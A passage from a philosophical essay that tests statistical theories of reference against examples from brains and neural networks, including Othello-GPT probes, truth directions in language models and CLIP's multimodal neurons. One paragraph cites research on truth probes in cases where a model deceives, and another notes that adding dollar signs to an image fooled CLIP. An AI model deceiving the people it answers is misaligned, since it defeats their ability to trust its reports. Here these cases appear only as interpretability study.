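These methods show that comparing causes is practical on a large scale, and that the comparison needs both conditional probabilities. Comparing vehicles is much rarer, and none of the methods applies condition 2 as Usher states it. The results also depend on which concepts someone thought to include. If "illnesses of dogs" were missing from the table, "epilepsy in dogs" would have the highest IoU, at 0.17 against 0.11 for "dogs", and the scores for the remaining three labels would not show which label was missing. A low best score can be a sign of a missing label, but it could also mean that the feature responds to several unrelated things.

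When a language model writes the labels, the list of possible labels is much longer but still limited. OpenAI notes that a neuron may represent something that people have no word for, or behave in a way that no short explanation can capture. Eliasmith hoped that the statistical approach would let researchers discover surprising referents, but so far most of these methods can find one only if a person or a language model has first described it.

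## Choosing between near and distant causes

The examples so far have mostly compared dogs with foxes. But a dog triggers DOG through light, retinal activity and earlier brain activity. These are causes of DOG too, and the mathematics of statistical dependence makes them stronger candidates than the dog for what DOG refers to.

### Why nearer causes score higher

Suppose a distant cause S affects a vehicle R only through an intermediate X, such as the pattern on the retina. Once we know X, learning S tells us nothing more about R. It follows that

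I(X;R) = I(S;R) + I(X;R|S),

where the last term is the information that X carries about R when we already know S. This term can't be negative, so the average mutual information between S and R can't exceed that between X and R. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. The dog and the retinal pattern tie only if, once we know whether a dog is present, the pattern makes no further difference to R.

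Usher's condition 1 has the same tendency, because the forward probability for dogs is an average over the patterns that dogs produce:

P(R|S) = P(x₁|S)P(R|x₁) + P(x₂|S)P(R|x₂) + …

Suppose dogs produce three kinds of pattern. How reliably dogs trigger R is then a weighted average of how reliably each pattern does. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one pattern triggers R at least as reliably as dogs do.

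| Pattern on the retina | Share of dogs that produce it | Forward probability of DOG |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Partly hidden | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Blurred | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.8, the usual figure for dogs, but the clear pattern has 0.95. By condition 1, DOG refers to the clear pattern.

Treating each candidate as a yes-or-no variable doesn't avoid the problem. The clear pattern alone might carry less average information about DOG than dogs do, because four dogs in ten don't produce it. But we can group patterns however we like, and some group always carries at least as much information about DOG as dogs do. Sorting patterns by whether a dog produced them is inconsistent, because the same blur sometimes comes from a dog and sometimes from a bush. The best sorting that always puts a given pattern in the same group carries at least as much information about DOG as this inconsistent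 one.

Artiga and Sebastián apply the problem to the fusiform face area, a region of the cortex that responds strongly to faces. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex mainly through the thalamus. If some set of neurons in the thalamus is active whenever a face is in view, activity in the face area will normally depend more strongly on those neurons than on faces. The rule then implies that the face area represents those neurons. Artiga and Sebastián add that excluding brain states wouldn't be enough. People recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, and they detect those by their simpler features, so at each step activity in the face area depends at least as strongly on the nearer cause. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't help either, because photons are arguably as natural a kind as dogs.

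### Eliasmith's arguments for the dog

Eliasmith can't rule out light as a referent, because he thinks the cones in the retina refer to photons. He also thinks a map of the visual field in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes, refers to the average rate at which photons arrive. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to the orientation of edges under many kinds of lighting, so they refer to something beyond the light. Some groups of neurons near the end of the visual pathway refer to individual objects, such as a particular dog. So he has to explain why these neurons, unlike the cones, refer to the dog and not to the light coming from it.

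He first points out that DOG doesn't depend on any particular photon. A photon ceases to exist when a retinal cell absorbs it, while DOG keeps firing, and DOG would have occurred without that photon. This is true, but the rule compares classes of causes, so the relevant rival is light arriving in any of the patterns that lead to DOG. DOG depends very strongly on that class.

Eliasmith anticipates this and considers a more carefully defined set: all the photons that have ever bounced off the dog, just before they reach the retina. He replies that the dog is a far simpler referent, and that bouncing off it is what these photons have in common. This seems to be his best argument, but it changes the rule, because the referent is no longer the candidate with the strongest dependence. Someone applying the new rule has to know how much dependence to give up for how much simplicity.

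He also argues that dogs are furry, noisy and smelly, so light is only part of what DOG depends on. We can test this with an example in which a dog is present half the time. When present, it produces a certain pattern in the eyes and a certain pattern in the ears, each with probability 0.7 and independently of the other. Neither pattern occurs without a dog, and DOG occurs whenever at least one of them does.

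| Candidate | Forward probability of DOG | Average measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.91 | 0.78 bits |
| Pattern in the eyes | 1 | 0.58 bits |
| Pattern in the ears | 1 | 0.58 bits |
| Either pattern | 1 | 0.99 bits |

On the average measure, the dog scores higher than each sense taken separately, as Eliasmith says it should. The data-processing inequality allows this because the dog can affect DOG without going through the eyes. But the inequality does apply to the eyes and ears together, and "either pattern" scores higher than the dog. Eliasmith again answers that the dog is simpler, because it is the source of both patterns. On the forward probability, the dog scores lower than even a single sense.

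Eliasmith's remaining argument appeals to how DOG is used. DOG leads to further states that ascribe properties to its referent, such as being vicious, and light can't be vicious. However, this assumes that the further states are about viciousness and not about the patterns of light and sound that vicious dogs produce. The rule would have to choose between viciousness and those patterns too. Eliasmith accepts that if the referents were photons, the properties would probably also be different. He relies instead on simplicity and on agreement with sciences such as biology and astronomy, which deal with dogs and stars.

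### Trading dependence for simplicity

Statisticians have ways of deciding how much fit to give up for simplicity. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, use one of them, the Akaike Information Criterion, to compare near and distant causes. It estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = ln(probability of the data under the fitted model) − number of adjustable parameters.

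A higher score is better. Adding parameters usually improves the fit to the data already collected, but some of that improvement comes from fitting chance patterns that won't recur, so the formula subtracts one point per parameter.

To connect this to meaning, Roche and Sober assume that a neural state means whatever causally raises its probability. They don't defend this as a theory of content, but hope their results will carry over to better theories. They then compare models of a state in a frog's brain. In one model, flies cause the state. In another, ten retinal patterns cause it, each raising its probability by a different amount.

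| Model | Probability of the data | Adjustable parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.1 | 1 | −3.3 |
| Ten retinal patterns with different effects | 0.9 | 10 | −10.1 |
| Ten retinal patterns with the same effect | 0.9 | 1 | −1.1 |

The fly scores better than the ten patterns in the second row, although it fits the data much less well. The third row, which comes from a footnote, reverses the result. If all ten patterns raise the probability equally, one parameter covers them and the retina scores better. Roche and Sober suspect that the patterns' effects usually differ, and cite the way animals see an object's size and shape as constant while its image on the retina changes.

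The formula counts a description's parameters and ignores its length in words. Suppose a unit in a network is active for exactly 40,000 of the images in a collection. The description "one of these 40,000 images" needs no more parameters than "dog", and it fits the unit's activity perfectly. Making the list is arguably a way of fitting the data, but the formula as it stands doesn't count this.

The result also depends on the amount of data. The model with ten different effects has nine more parameters than the fly model, however many observations we make. If the retinal patterns improve the log probability by an average of 0.01 per observation, the total improvement reaches nine after 900 observations, which offsets the extra parameters. The frog's state would then mean "fly" to a researcher with 500 observations and a set of retinal patterns to one with 5,000. Roche and Sober can accept this,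 because they ask only which hypothesis the evidence favours, not what makes a state mean one thing rather than another. Eliasmith has to answer that second question, so he can't simply borrow their formula.

### The exclusion clause

For causes inside the brain, Eliasmith argues for the exclusion clause with the example of reaching for a pen, instead of relying on simplicity. The brain sends a command to the arm and a copy to an emulator, a circuit that predicts the signals that sensors in the arm will send back. The prediction is ready before the signals arrive, so the brain can correct the movement sooner.

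The emulator's activity depends most strongly on those returning signals, and energy passes from the emulator to them. Eliasmith excludes the signals as referents because the computational description of the brain covers their relation to the emulator. The position of the arm isn't part of that description, so it is the referent. He can't exclude the signals for coming later, because he allows referents that come after their vehicles, such as the eye positions that some neurons control.

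The clause allows some brain states to be referents. Suppose someone watches a live scan of their own brain and thinks about a neural state shown on the screen. The thought may depend most strongly on that state, but the dependence runs through a scanner, a screen and the person's eyes, so the brain's own computations don't account for it. Eliasmith therefore accepts the neural state as the referent, and states more exactly that referents "do not fall under computational descriptions that account for the statistical dependency". Eliasmith's 2005 chapter drops this qualification and applies the rule only outside the system, which seems to rule out the neural state on the screen.

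One of Artiga and Sebastián's objections is that the clause is circular. Many philosophers think computations operate on representations, so we would need to know which states are representations before we could tell which relations are computational. Eliasmith could reply that his description covers only how neurons encode and transform signals, which physiologists can study without first deciding what the signals mean. The objection is weaker still for an artificial network, because its program specifies every operation, and we can see which units feed into which without knowing what any of them represents.

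Another objection is that the clause does not exclude near causes outside the nervous system, such as photons and things that merely look like faces. The objection is correct, so Eliasmith also needs his other arguments.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that the clause excludes too much, since some brain states represent states of the body or the brain. The body seems less of a problem than they suggest, because Eliasmith's description covers neurons, so the position of an arm or the rate of a heartbeat can still be a referent. Brain states are a harder case, because people seem able to notice their own thoughts without a scanner, presumably through ordinary neural processing. The clause then implies that someone can refer to one of their own neural states by watching it on a screen but not by introspection.

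They suggest adding the notion of function. A state might depend most strongly on something near and still have the function of representing something distant. But they point out that if functions determine the referent even when the state depends most strongly on something else, it isn't obvious what dependence contributes. Heemskerk's theory keeps a role for both by using functions only to narrow the candidates, but the functions would have to exclude every near cause on which the state depends more strongly than it does on the dog.

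### Pixels, tokens and text

We have to decide where an image classifier's computation begins before we can apply the exclusion clause to it. Its input is a list of pixel values, and every activation is a fixed function of them. If the pixels lie outside the computational description, no other cause can have a stronger statistical dependence with a unit's activation, so each unit refers to a set of pixel patterns, even if it detects dogs well.

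It seems better to count the pixels as inside the network. The first layer multiplies them by its weights, so they correspond to the responses of the cones rather than to the light. The nearest candidate referent outside the network is then the light that reached the camera, and Eliasmith would have to argue, as he does for animals, that the referent is the dog rather than this light.

A language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words that a program has converted into numbers. By the same reasoning, tokens are part of the computation. But the text determines the tokens, and the writer's beliefs influence the text.

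Suppose a model reads messages from park wardens about whether there is a dog in the park. There is a dog half the time. The wardens are right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a dog. In five per cent of their messages, they slip and write the opposite of what they believe. The model has a state that occurs exactly when a message reports a dog.

| Candidate | Forward probability of the state | Average measure |
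|---|---|---|
| The message reports a dog | 1 | 1 bit |
| The warden believes there is a dog | 0.95 | 0.71 bits |
| There is a dog | 0.86 | 0.42 bits |

If we exclude tokens, the referent is the message. If we also exclude the message, perhaps because the computer that carries it is part of the system, the referent is the warden's belief. The dog would be the referent only if we excluded the belief too, and the clause doesn't justify that, because the warden isn't part of the computation.

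Eliasmith's moon-rock case is the closest his theory comes to learning from text. In it, energy from the rock reaches a listener through an astronaut's words. Eliasmith regards the astronaut as one more link in the causal chain, like air or light in other cases. He adds that a good description can give the listener a state that depends strongly on the thing described. On this view, a language model is in causal contact with everything people describe from experience in its training text.

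Contact makes the rock a candidate, but not necessarily the strongest one. If a listener knows moon rocks only from the astronaut, the listener's state depends at least as strongly on the astronaut's words as on the rock. On Eliasmith's theory, a person's unicorn state refers to pictures and films, but he assumes it would depend even more strongly on real unicorns if there were any. The data-processing inequality implies that if someone had seen unicorns only in pictures, their state could not depend more strongly on the unicorns than on the pictures.

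On Ryder's theory, a state refers to whatever explains a set of correlations, so the theory would handle the moon rock better. If many astronauts describe the same rocks in similar ways, the rocks explain why their descriptions agree.

Models pick up facts about distant things from text. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined a study in which linear probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations that their names produced in Llama 2, a language model. For places around the world, the probes explained 88 per cent of the variation in the smaller version of the model and 91 per cent in the larger. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone explained 61 per cent, so the activations also predicted most of the remaining variation. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33 per cent, and the probes explained 22 per cent in the smaller version and 36 per cent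 in the larger, so there was no good evidence that the model had learned the city's layout.

Much as in the moon-rock case, the result for world places suggests that the real positions of cities influenced what people wrote, and that the writing influenced the model's weights. But in the finished model, a place's name determines the activations exactly, while its position doesn't, so the name remains the stronger candidate.

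### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts legal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes its training data as 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as D3 followed by E3, and never the rules or a board.

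A nonlinear probe could recover the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations, but a linear probe was right only about 75 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time. The labels suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, working out the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) cites the same finding for models that play chess.

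We can apply the statistical rules to an idealised version of one such direction. Suppose it is active exactly when the disc on D3 is "mine". Suppose also that the disc is equally likely to be black or white, regardless of whose turn it is.

| Candidate | Forward probability of the direction | Average measure |
|---|---|---|
| The disc is mine | 1 | 1 bit |
| The disc is black | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| The disc is black and Black is to move | 1 | 0.31 bits |

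The average measure selects "mine", while under condition 1 "mine" ties with the narrower class in the last row. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more broadly that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. Here the statistical approach has produced the kind of surprising referent Eliasmith hoped for, although someone had to think of the candidate first.

His preference for standard categories might have given a different answer. If the vehicle is a whole layer that also encodes whose turn it is, "black or white" and "mine or yours" carry the same information, because each can be converted into the other once the turn is known. "Black or white" is the more standard way to describe an Othello board.

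The activations encode the effects of turning discs over, not just the list of moves. Garg tested this by predicting the board from who placed each disc, ignoring any later flips. When discs were labelled black or white, this method was right 80 per cent of the time, which is better than the linear probe. When they were labelled "mine" or "yours", it was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the linear probe.

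The model also uses this information. When Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a direction to the activations, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. The original experiments had obtained similar results, even with boards that no legal game could produce. But the model doesn't always predict moves from the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

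Later work has supported the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the board as an external state that the network represents. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the network has learned an internal model of the rules and the board.

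It is less clear whether Eliasmith's rule agrees. The moves determine the position, so "D3 is mine" is true exactly when "the moves so far are among those that leave D3 mine" is true, and the direction depends equally on both. Simplicity strongly favours the square, since the list of move sequences would be enormous. So do the experiments with impossible boards, because the model still predicts moves that fit these boards even though no legal sequence of moves leads to them.

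But Eliasmith also requires a referent to exchange energy with its vehicle, and these games had no physical board. The program that generated them presumably kept some record of the position to find legal moves, and this record could be the referent during training. If a researcher types in a new sequence of moves, there may be no such record, yet the direction responds as before. The rule would then seem to make the direction refer to the moves, much as it makes a unicorn state refer to pictures. Without the energy requirement, the direction could refer to an abstract board, but Eliasmith needs the requirement to avoid concluding that two people watching a cat represent each other's brains.

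### Directions that track truth

A list of Othello moves can't be wrong about the position it produces, but text about the world often contains mistakes. A language model's state could therefore track either what is true or what people commonly write. This ambiguity affects how to interpret the directions researchers have found in language models that separate true statements from false ones.

Suppose a direction is active for 95 per cent of statements that most texts support and 5 per cent of other statements, whether or not the statements are true. On a test of well-known facts and obvious falsehoods, it will classify 95 per cent correctly and appear to detect truth very well. If half the true statements in the test are obscure and half the false ones are popular misconceptions, it will do no better than chance.

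Garg's analysis rules out the simpler explanation that truth probes respond to wording. On two sets of statements comparing numbers, a classifier that saw only words and fragments of words reached 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so high scores on those sets are weak evidence about the model. When Garg trained the classifier on these sets and tested it on statements about Spanish and English translations, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, while probes trained and tested the same way reached 97 per cent. The probes must be responding to something that true statements about numbers and translations have in common, but this could still be agreement with the model's training text.

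In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most examples in the training data. They propose that models learn this encoding because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore assign a higher probability to others.

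To test this, they trained small networks on sequences that paired two subjects with attributes, such as France with Paris and Churchill with British. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Knowing whether the first attribute was correct therefore helped to predict the second, reducing uncertainty about it by up to 1 bit when the two kinds of sequence were equally common. The networks first memorised the usual pairs and later developed a linear separation between correct and incorrect ones. Here, a "correct" attribute is the one that the data usually pair with a subject, so the networks needed no contact with France or Churchill to learn the distinction.

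The toy networks show that a truth direction can arise this way, but not that the directions in large models did. A better test is to change the text and leave the world as it is. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this by giving models false facts in prompts or in synthetic training documents. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes then tended to classify the false facts as true. The results for conversations were weaker and harder to interpret, because the probes gave high readings for the false facts even in the original model. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a related finding that, in dialogues between two models, one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether something was true.

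These results favour text over the world, but they don't show that the directions track how often people say something. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked for a direction that separates falsehoods people believed in some past era from claims that were false even by that era's standards. This direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so a claim doesn't register as true just because it was once widely believed. This leaves open whether the truth direction tracks what most people say now, and the paper warns that truth probes may respond to coherence or likelihood.

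The model's own answer is another candidate referent, since Eliasmith allows a referent to come after its vehicle. When a model answers honestly, its answer is usually correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe trained only on honest answers could therefore be tracking either the correct answer or the model's answer, and recommends including cases in which the model deceives. In its experiments, the probes followed the correct answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones.

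A network may also need more than one direction to represent truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites evidence that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that a plane spanned by two directions works for both. This evidence fits Eliasmith's theory, in which a vehicle can be a whole population, better than it fits a search for a single truth unit.

Statements that nobody has written down would help separate truth from popularity. If a direction were active for correct sums of large numbers and inactive for incorrect ones, and none of these sums appeared in any text, the direction could hardly depend most strongly on what people commonly say. By the data-processing inequality, it would still depend at least as strongly on the digits in the prompt as on the truth of the sum. Eliasmith would therefore again need the exclusion clause or an appeal to simplicity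 to make truth the referent.

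## Telling an error from a different content

When a fox triggers DOG, DOG could refer only to dogs and have been triggered in error, or it could refer to both dogs and foxes and have been triggered correctly. This is the disjunction problem, and both statistical theories are attempts to solve it by considering more than that single occasion.

Usher attributes errors to noise. The brain's response to the same stimulus varies, so a fox that usually triggers FOX will sometimes trigger DOG. DOG's referent depends on the ranking of causes over many occasions, so one such error doesn't change it. Usher adds that noise can improve performance, especially when an animal has to respond quickly.

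Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 10. The faint rustle of a predator gives an input of 9, and background sound alone gives 8.5, so without noise the neuron never fires. If noise adds a random amount between −2 and 2, the neuron fires for a quarter of the rustles and on an eighth of the occasions with only background sound. The animal now detects some predators but also has some false alarms.

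Eliasmith explains an error as a difference between a representation's general referent, which it depends on most over all stimulus conditions, and its occurrent referent, which it depends on most under the current conditions. The representation DOG depends most on dogs over all conditions, but in poor light it may depend most on a particular cat, and it then misrepresents the cat.

### "Dog or this cat"

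Eliasmith rules out "dog or this cat" as DOG's general referent because, over all conditions, this cat has a stronger dependence with the animal's CAT state than with its DOG state. He also rules out the narrower "dog or this cat in this light", like "dog in good light", because it names a stimulus condition.

The answer about CAT relies on a comparison between vehicles, which Eliasmith's rule as stated doesn't include. This comparison works much like Usher's condition 2, so it too would prevent a visual and an auditory state from both referring to an object's path.

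The answer also assumes that the animal has a CAT state. In the earlier comparison of average mutual information, "dog or fox" scored slightly higher than "dog". If the animal has a FOX state that depends more strongly on foxes, Eliasmith can remove foxes from DOG's referent. If it has no such state, they stay in the referent, and a fox triggering DOG is not an error. So whether DOG can misrepresent foxes may depend on what other states the animal has.

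### Three standards of error

Eliasmith can accept this result because he distinguishes three standards of error:

- **Personal:** someone represents a thing less well than they could have with the same skills and experience.
- **Social:** their representation disagrees with those of the observers who set the norm, such as experts.
- **Absolute:** their representation disagrees with how things really are.

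The standards are independent. If everyone calls a certain black dog brown, a person who does the same makes an absolute error but not a social one. When someone who can't tell dogs from cats calls a cat a dog, they make a social error, because other people's states distinguish the two animals. They don't make a personal error, because they could not have done better.

Eliasmith defines the social standard by applying the statistical rule to the states of the relevant observers instead of the individual's, and the absolute standard by applying it to the states of relevant possible observers. If a sample of twin water reached Earth before anyone knew chemistry, a person who took it for water would be wrong only by the absolute standard, since later chemists could tell the liquids apart.

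Eliasmith adds that whether something is a disjunction depends on how it is described. What other people call "dogs or cats" may be a single category for someone who can't distinguish them. This seems right, but it means that we often can't tell from one brain's statistics alone whether an error has occurred, because we also have to choose whose distinctions count.

### Accuracy and precision

Eliasmith also rejects the assumption that every representation is either right or wrong. Suppose someone sees a black dog and then has to pick out its exact shade from colour patches. They will choose black over brown, but they will choose wrongly if the patches are similar enough. If getting any property wrong counts as misrepresentation, nobody ever represents a dog correctly. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable because a spike carries only about three bits, enough to distinguish eight equally likely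 values.

Eliasmith therefore prefers to call representations better or worse, using two ideas from the theory of measurement. A measurement is accurate if it is close to the true value, and several measurements are precise if they are close to one another. Suppose an object is 5 degrees to the right. A population of neurons that gives 4.7 degrees every time is precise but slightly inaccurate. One that gives 3, 5 and 7 degrees on three occasions is accurate on average but imprecise.

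This works well for shades and positions, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. A fox that triggers DOG is a poor match for the content "dog" but a perfect match for "dog or fox", so we have to know the content before we can measure how far it is from the truth.

Eliasmith treats hallucinations as very inaccurate representations. On his account, a hallucination of a dog has some cause in the world, which is its referent, and the brain ascribes the wrong properties to that cause, including the wrong location. But some hallucinations may come from spontaneous activity in the brain. The exclusion clause rules out that activity as a referent, so under the theory such a hallucination must either have an outside cause or be about nothing.

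### A state that is usually wrong

A bird is safer if it sometimes flees from nothing than if it sometimes ignores a cat. Its CAT state may therefore occur far more often without a cat than with one. The appendix to Eliasmith's dissertation proves that such a state can still refer to cats. Let

x = P(CAT|cat), y = P(CAT|non-cat) and a = P(cat).

The overall probability of CAT is

P(CAT) = ax + (1 − a)y.

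The pointwise ratio is x/P(CAT) for cats and y/P(CAT) for non-cats, so the difference between them is

(x − y)/P(CAT).

P(CAT) is positive, so the state depends more on cats if and only if x is greater than y. The frequency of cats affects only the denominator, which is the same for both.

Suppose cats are present 5 per cent of the time, x is 0.9 and y is 0.6. In 1,000 moments, we would expect the following.

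| What is present | Moments | Moments with CAT | Forward probability | Pointwise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 1.46 |
| No cat | 950 | 570 | 0.6 | 0.98 |

A cat is present for only 45 of the 615 occurrences of CAT (7 per cent). But CAT is more likely than usual when a cat is present and slightly less likely when one is absent, so CAT refers to cats.

The appendix mislabels the second term of its first inequality. The inequality should compare cats with non-cats as causes of CAT, but the label describes the dependence between a cat and the absence of CAT. The expression the appendix then subtracts, y/P(CAT), is correct. The error is harmless because the inequality as labelled is also true exactly when x is greater than y. It requires x to exceed P(CAT), which is an average of x and y.

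A more important limitation is that the proof compares cats only with all non-cats taken together. Suppose rustling leaves are present in 100 of the 950 moments without a cat, and trigger CAT in 95 of those 100. Cats still score higher than non-cats as a whole (0.9 against 0.6), but rustling leaves score higher than cats (0.95 against 0.9). The result also depends on using the pointwise measure. On the average measure, cats and non-cats always tie, because knowing whether a cat is present is the same as knowing whether one is absent.

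### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián also argue that statistical theories can't allow for some common errors, using the example of predators that mistake droneflies for bees. Suppose that 40 per cent of the insects are bees and the rest are droneflies, and that each kind triggers the predator's state with a probability of 0.6. A dronefly is then present 60 per cent of the time when the state occurs. They hold that the state still means "bee", but bees don't meet condition 1 because the forward probabilities are equal.

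They also describe a stronger case. As droneflies become more common, a smaller share of the insects that look like bees can sting, so predators gain more by attacking them. Looking like a typical bee then protects real bees less, so they may evolve a different appearance. If bees come to trigger the state with probability 0.5 while droneflies still trigger it with probability 0.6, condition 1 selects droneflies, and the predator would be in error whenever it avoided a real bee.

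Neither case supports their broader claim that one could change a state's content by killing bees. If bees trigger the state with a probability of 0.6, killing nine in ten of them at random leaves that probability at 0.6, so condition 1 gives the same result. (Killing only some types of bee could change it, as with the cows on grass.)

Condition 2 is less obvious, because it uses backward probabilities, which do depend on how common bees are. Suppose a state BEE occurs with probability x when a bee is present and y on average when one isn't, and the corresponding figures for a rival state are x′ and y′. If b is the frequency of bees, condition 2 requires

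x / [bx + (1 − b)y] > x′ / [bx′ + (1 − b)y′].

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

x/y > x′/y′.

The frequency of bees no longer matters, but the mix of other things does, because it affects y and y′. Suppose bees trigger BEE with a probability of 0.6, droneflies with 0.5 and other insects with 0.05. A rival state, BUZZ, responds to bees with a probability of 0.5 and to all other insects with 0.1, so its ratio is 5. If half the insects other than bees are droneflies, y is 0.275 and the ratio for BEE is only 2.2, which is lower than BUZZ's, so BEE fails condition 2. If droneflies are 5 per cent of them, the ratio for BEE is 8.3 and it passes. Reducing the proportion of droneflies could therefore change what BEE refers to.

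The claim is more plausible for Eliasmith's rule with the average measure, which does depend on the frequency of each class. Artiga and Sebastián also write that false alarms can outnumber correct detections only if the referent is present more than half the time. But the algebra shows that, if x is greater than y, this can happen only if the referent is present less than half the time, as in the example of the bird.

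A defender of the statistical theories has two main replies to the remaining cases, the tie and the stronger case. One is to accept that the state refers to droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián find a similar suggestion in Rupert, who allows that if females respond more to males of another species than to males of their own, their state may represent those other males. Artiga and Sebastián object that this makes the behaviour mysterious, since the females' mating system exists because it led to mating with their own species.

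The other reply is that the state means "bee-looking thing", so the predator makes no error about either insect. Artiga and Sebastián grant that this is plausible for simple predators, but they reject it for people, who can think about bees even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

The objection is weaker than it looks for people, because they can inspect an insect more closely. Suppose that at a distance bees trigger a person's BEE state with a probability of 0.5 and droneflies with 0.6, while under a magnifying glass the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Bees then have a higher average probability of triggering the state if close inspections make up more than 11 per cent of encounters. For a bird that can never tell the insects apart, "bee-looking thing" seems a reasonable content for the state.

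But once we allow "bee-looking thing" as a candidate, it may be a better candidate than "bee" for people too, since a person recognises a bee by how it looks. Solving the disjunction problem can therefore make the distality problem worse. Roche and Sober examined 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them, and none solved both problems.

### Repairs from surprise and from learning

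Weissglass proposes greatest surprise reduction to solve the problems of both misrepresentation and disjunction. The theory handles the case of the usually mistaken bird well, because CAT reduces the surprisal of cats and slightly raises the surprisal of their absence. It does no better than Usher's condition 1 on the dronefly case, because it ranks causes the same way.

In Artiga and Sebastián's example, the two base rates, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1, so bees and droneflies are the only insects. The predator's state occurs 60 per cent of the time whichever insect is present, so it doesn't reduce the surprisal of either, and on Weissglass's theory it has no content. If we add other insects that rarely trigger the state, it reduces the surprisal of bees and droneflies equally, and it means "bee or dronefly". In the stronger case it means "dronefly".

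Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes a larger change by defining a state's content as whatever the state would probably come to indicate better if the animal's own error-correcting learning changed it. Content therefore depends on how learning would change the state, as well as on how the state responds now.

Buckner's example is an animal whose DUCK state responds to a plastic decoy. From past experience, the animal expects a duck to have feathers and to quack. When the decoy has no feathers and doesn't quack, the animal detects a mistake and gives more weight to quacking in future. It doesn't need to already know that DUCK means ducks, because it compares its expectations with simpler features that it can already perceive. Changes that improve its predictions tend to last, and they gradually make DUCK track ducks more closely.

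This gives an attractive account of early mistakes. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory based on her current responses might imply that her mental state referred to both. Buckner holds that it already meant "cat", because she would predictably learn the difference. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets even after they repeatedly turn out not to be flies has no content of this kind, though it may have a simpler kind.

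Droneflies are a harder case because a bird that avoids everything resembling a bee never finds out that some of these insects are harmless, so it has no error to learn from. If hunger occasionally leads it to eat one, its state may become a better sign of stinging insects, which would include wasps. Buckner can say that the bird is wrong about droneflies, but it is less clear that the resulting content is "bee".

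### Errors in a network without noise

Usher's explanation of error doesn't apply directly to artificial networks, because they normally have no internal noise. Their errors must come from variation in the stimuli, such as a fox photographed from an angle that makes it look like a dog.

Suppose we show a network 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of foxes, and DOG responds to 80 of the dogs and 10 of the foxes. By condition 1, DOG refers to dogs, and its responses to the 10 foxes are errors, as they would be in an animal. But the 90 photographs that trigger the unit also form a class. The forward probability of this class is 1, and if DOG refers to it, DOG has made no errors. For errors to be possible, we have to exclude classes defined by the unit's own responses. We need the same restriction for brains, but noise makes the need less noticeable, because even a clear picture of a dog may not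 trigger a neuron every time.

Noise in an animal's responses also makes Eliasmith's personal standard easy to apply. If an animal confuses a fox with a dog on two of ten showings of the same picture, it could clearly have done better. A network gives the same response to the same picture every time, so we have to vary the conditions. If DOG responds to only two of ten photographs of one fox, and a FOX unit responds to the rest, those two responses look like errors. If DOG responds to all ten, it may not distinguish that fox from a dog.

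Buckner's theory applies most naturally to a network that is still learning from its own predictions. Developers often fix a network's weights after training, and then nothing in the network corrects its mistakes. One could ask what further training would do, but for an image classifier the answer depends on the labels people supply. If they label some foxes as dogs, further training will make DOG a better sign of what they call dogs.

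### Written words in CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, has units that respond to both pictures and written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes one that responds to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes another that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it.

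Is the unit's response to "$$$" an error, or does the unit also refer to dollar signs? Suppose the unit is active for 200 of 10,000 images, with the following invented figures.

| Candidate | Images | Images where the unit is active | Forward probability | Average measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piggy bank | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.050 bits |
| "$$$" | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.020 bits |
| Either | 150 | 130 | 0.87 | 0.073 bits |

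The unit refers to piggy banks under condition 1, so its responses to "$$$" are errors. It refers to both piggy banks and dollar signs under the average measure, so those responses are not errors. If "$$$" triggered the unit with a probability of 0.95, the unit would refer to dollar signs under condition 1, and its responses to piggy banks would be errors.

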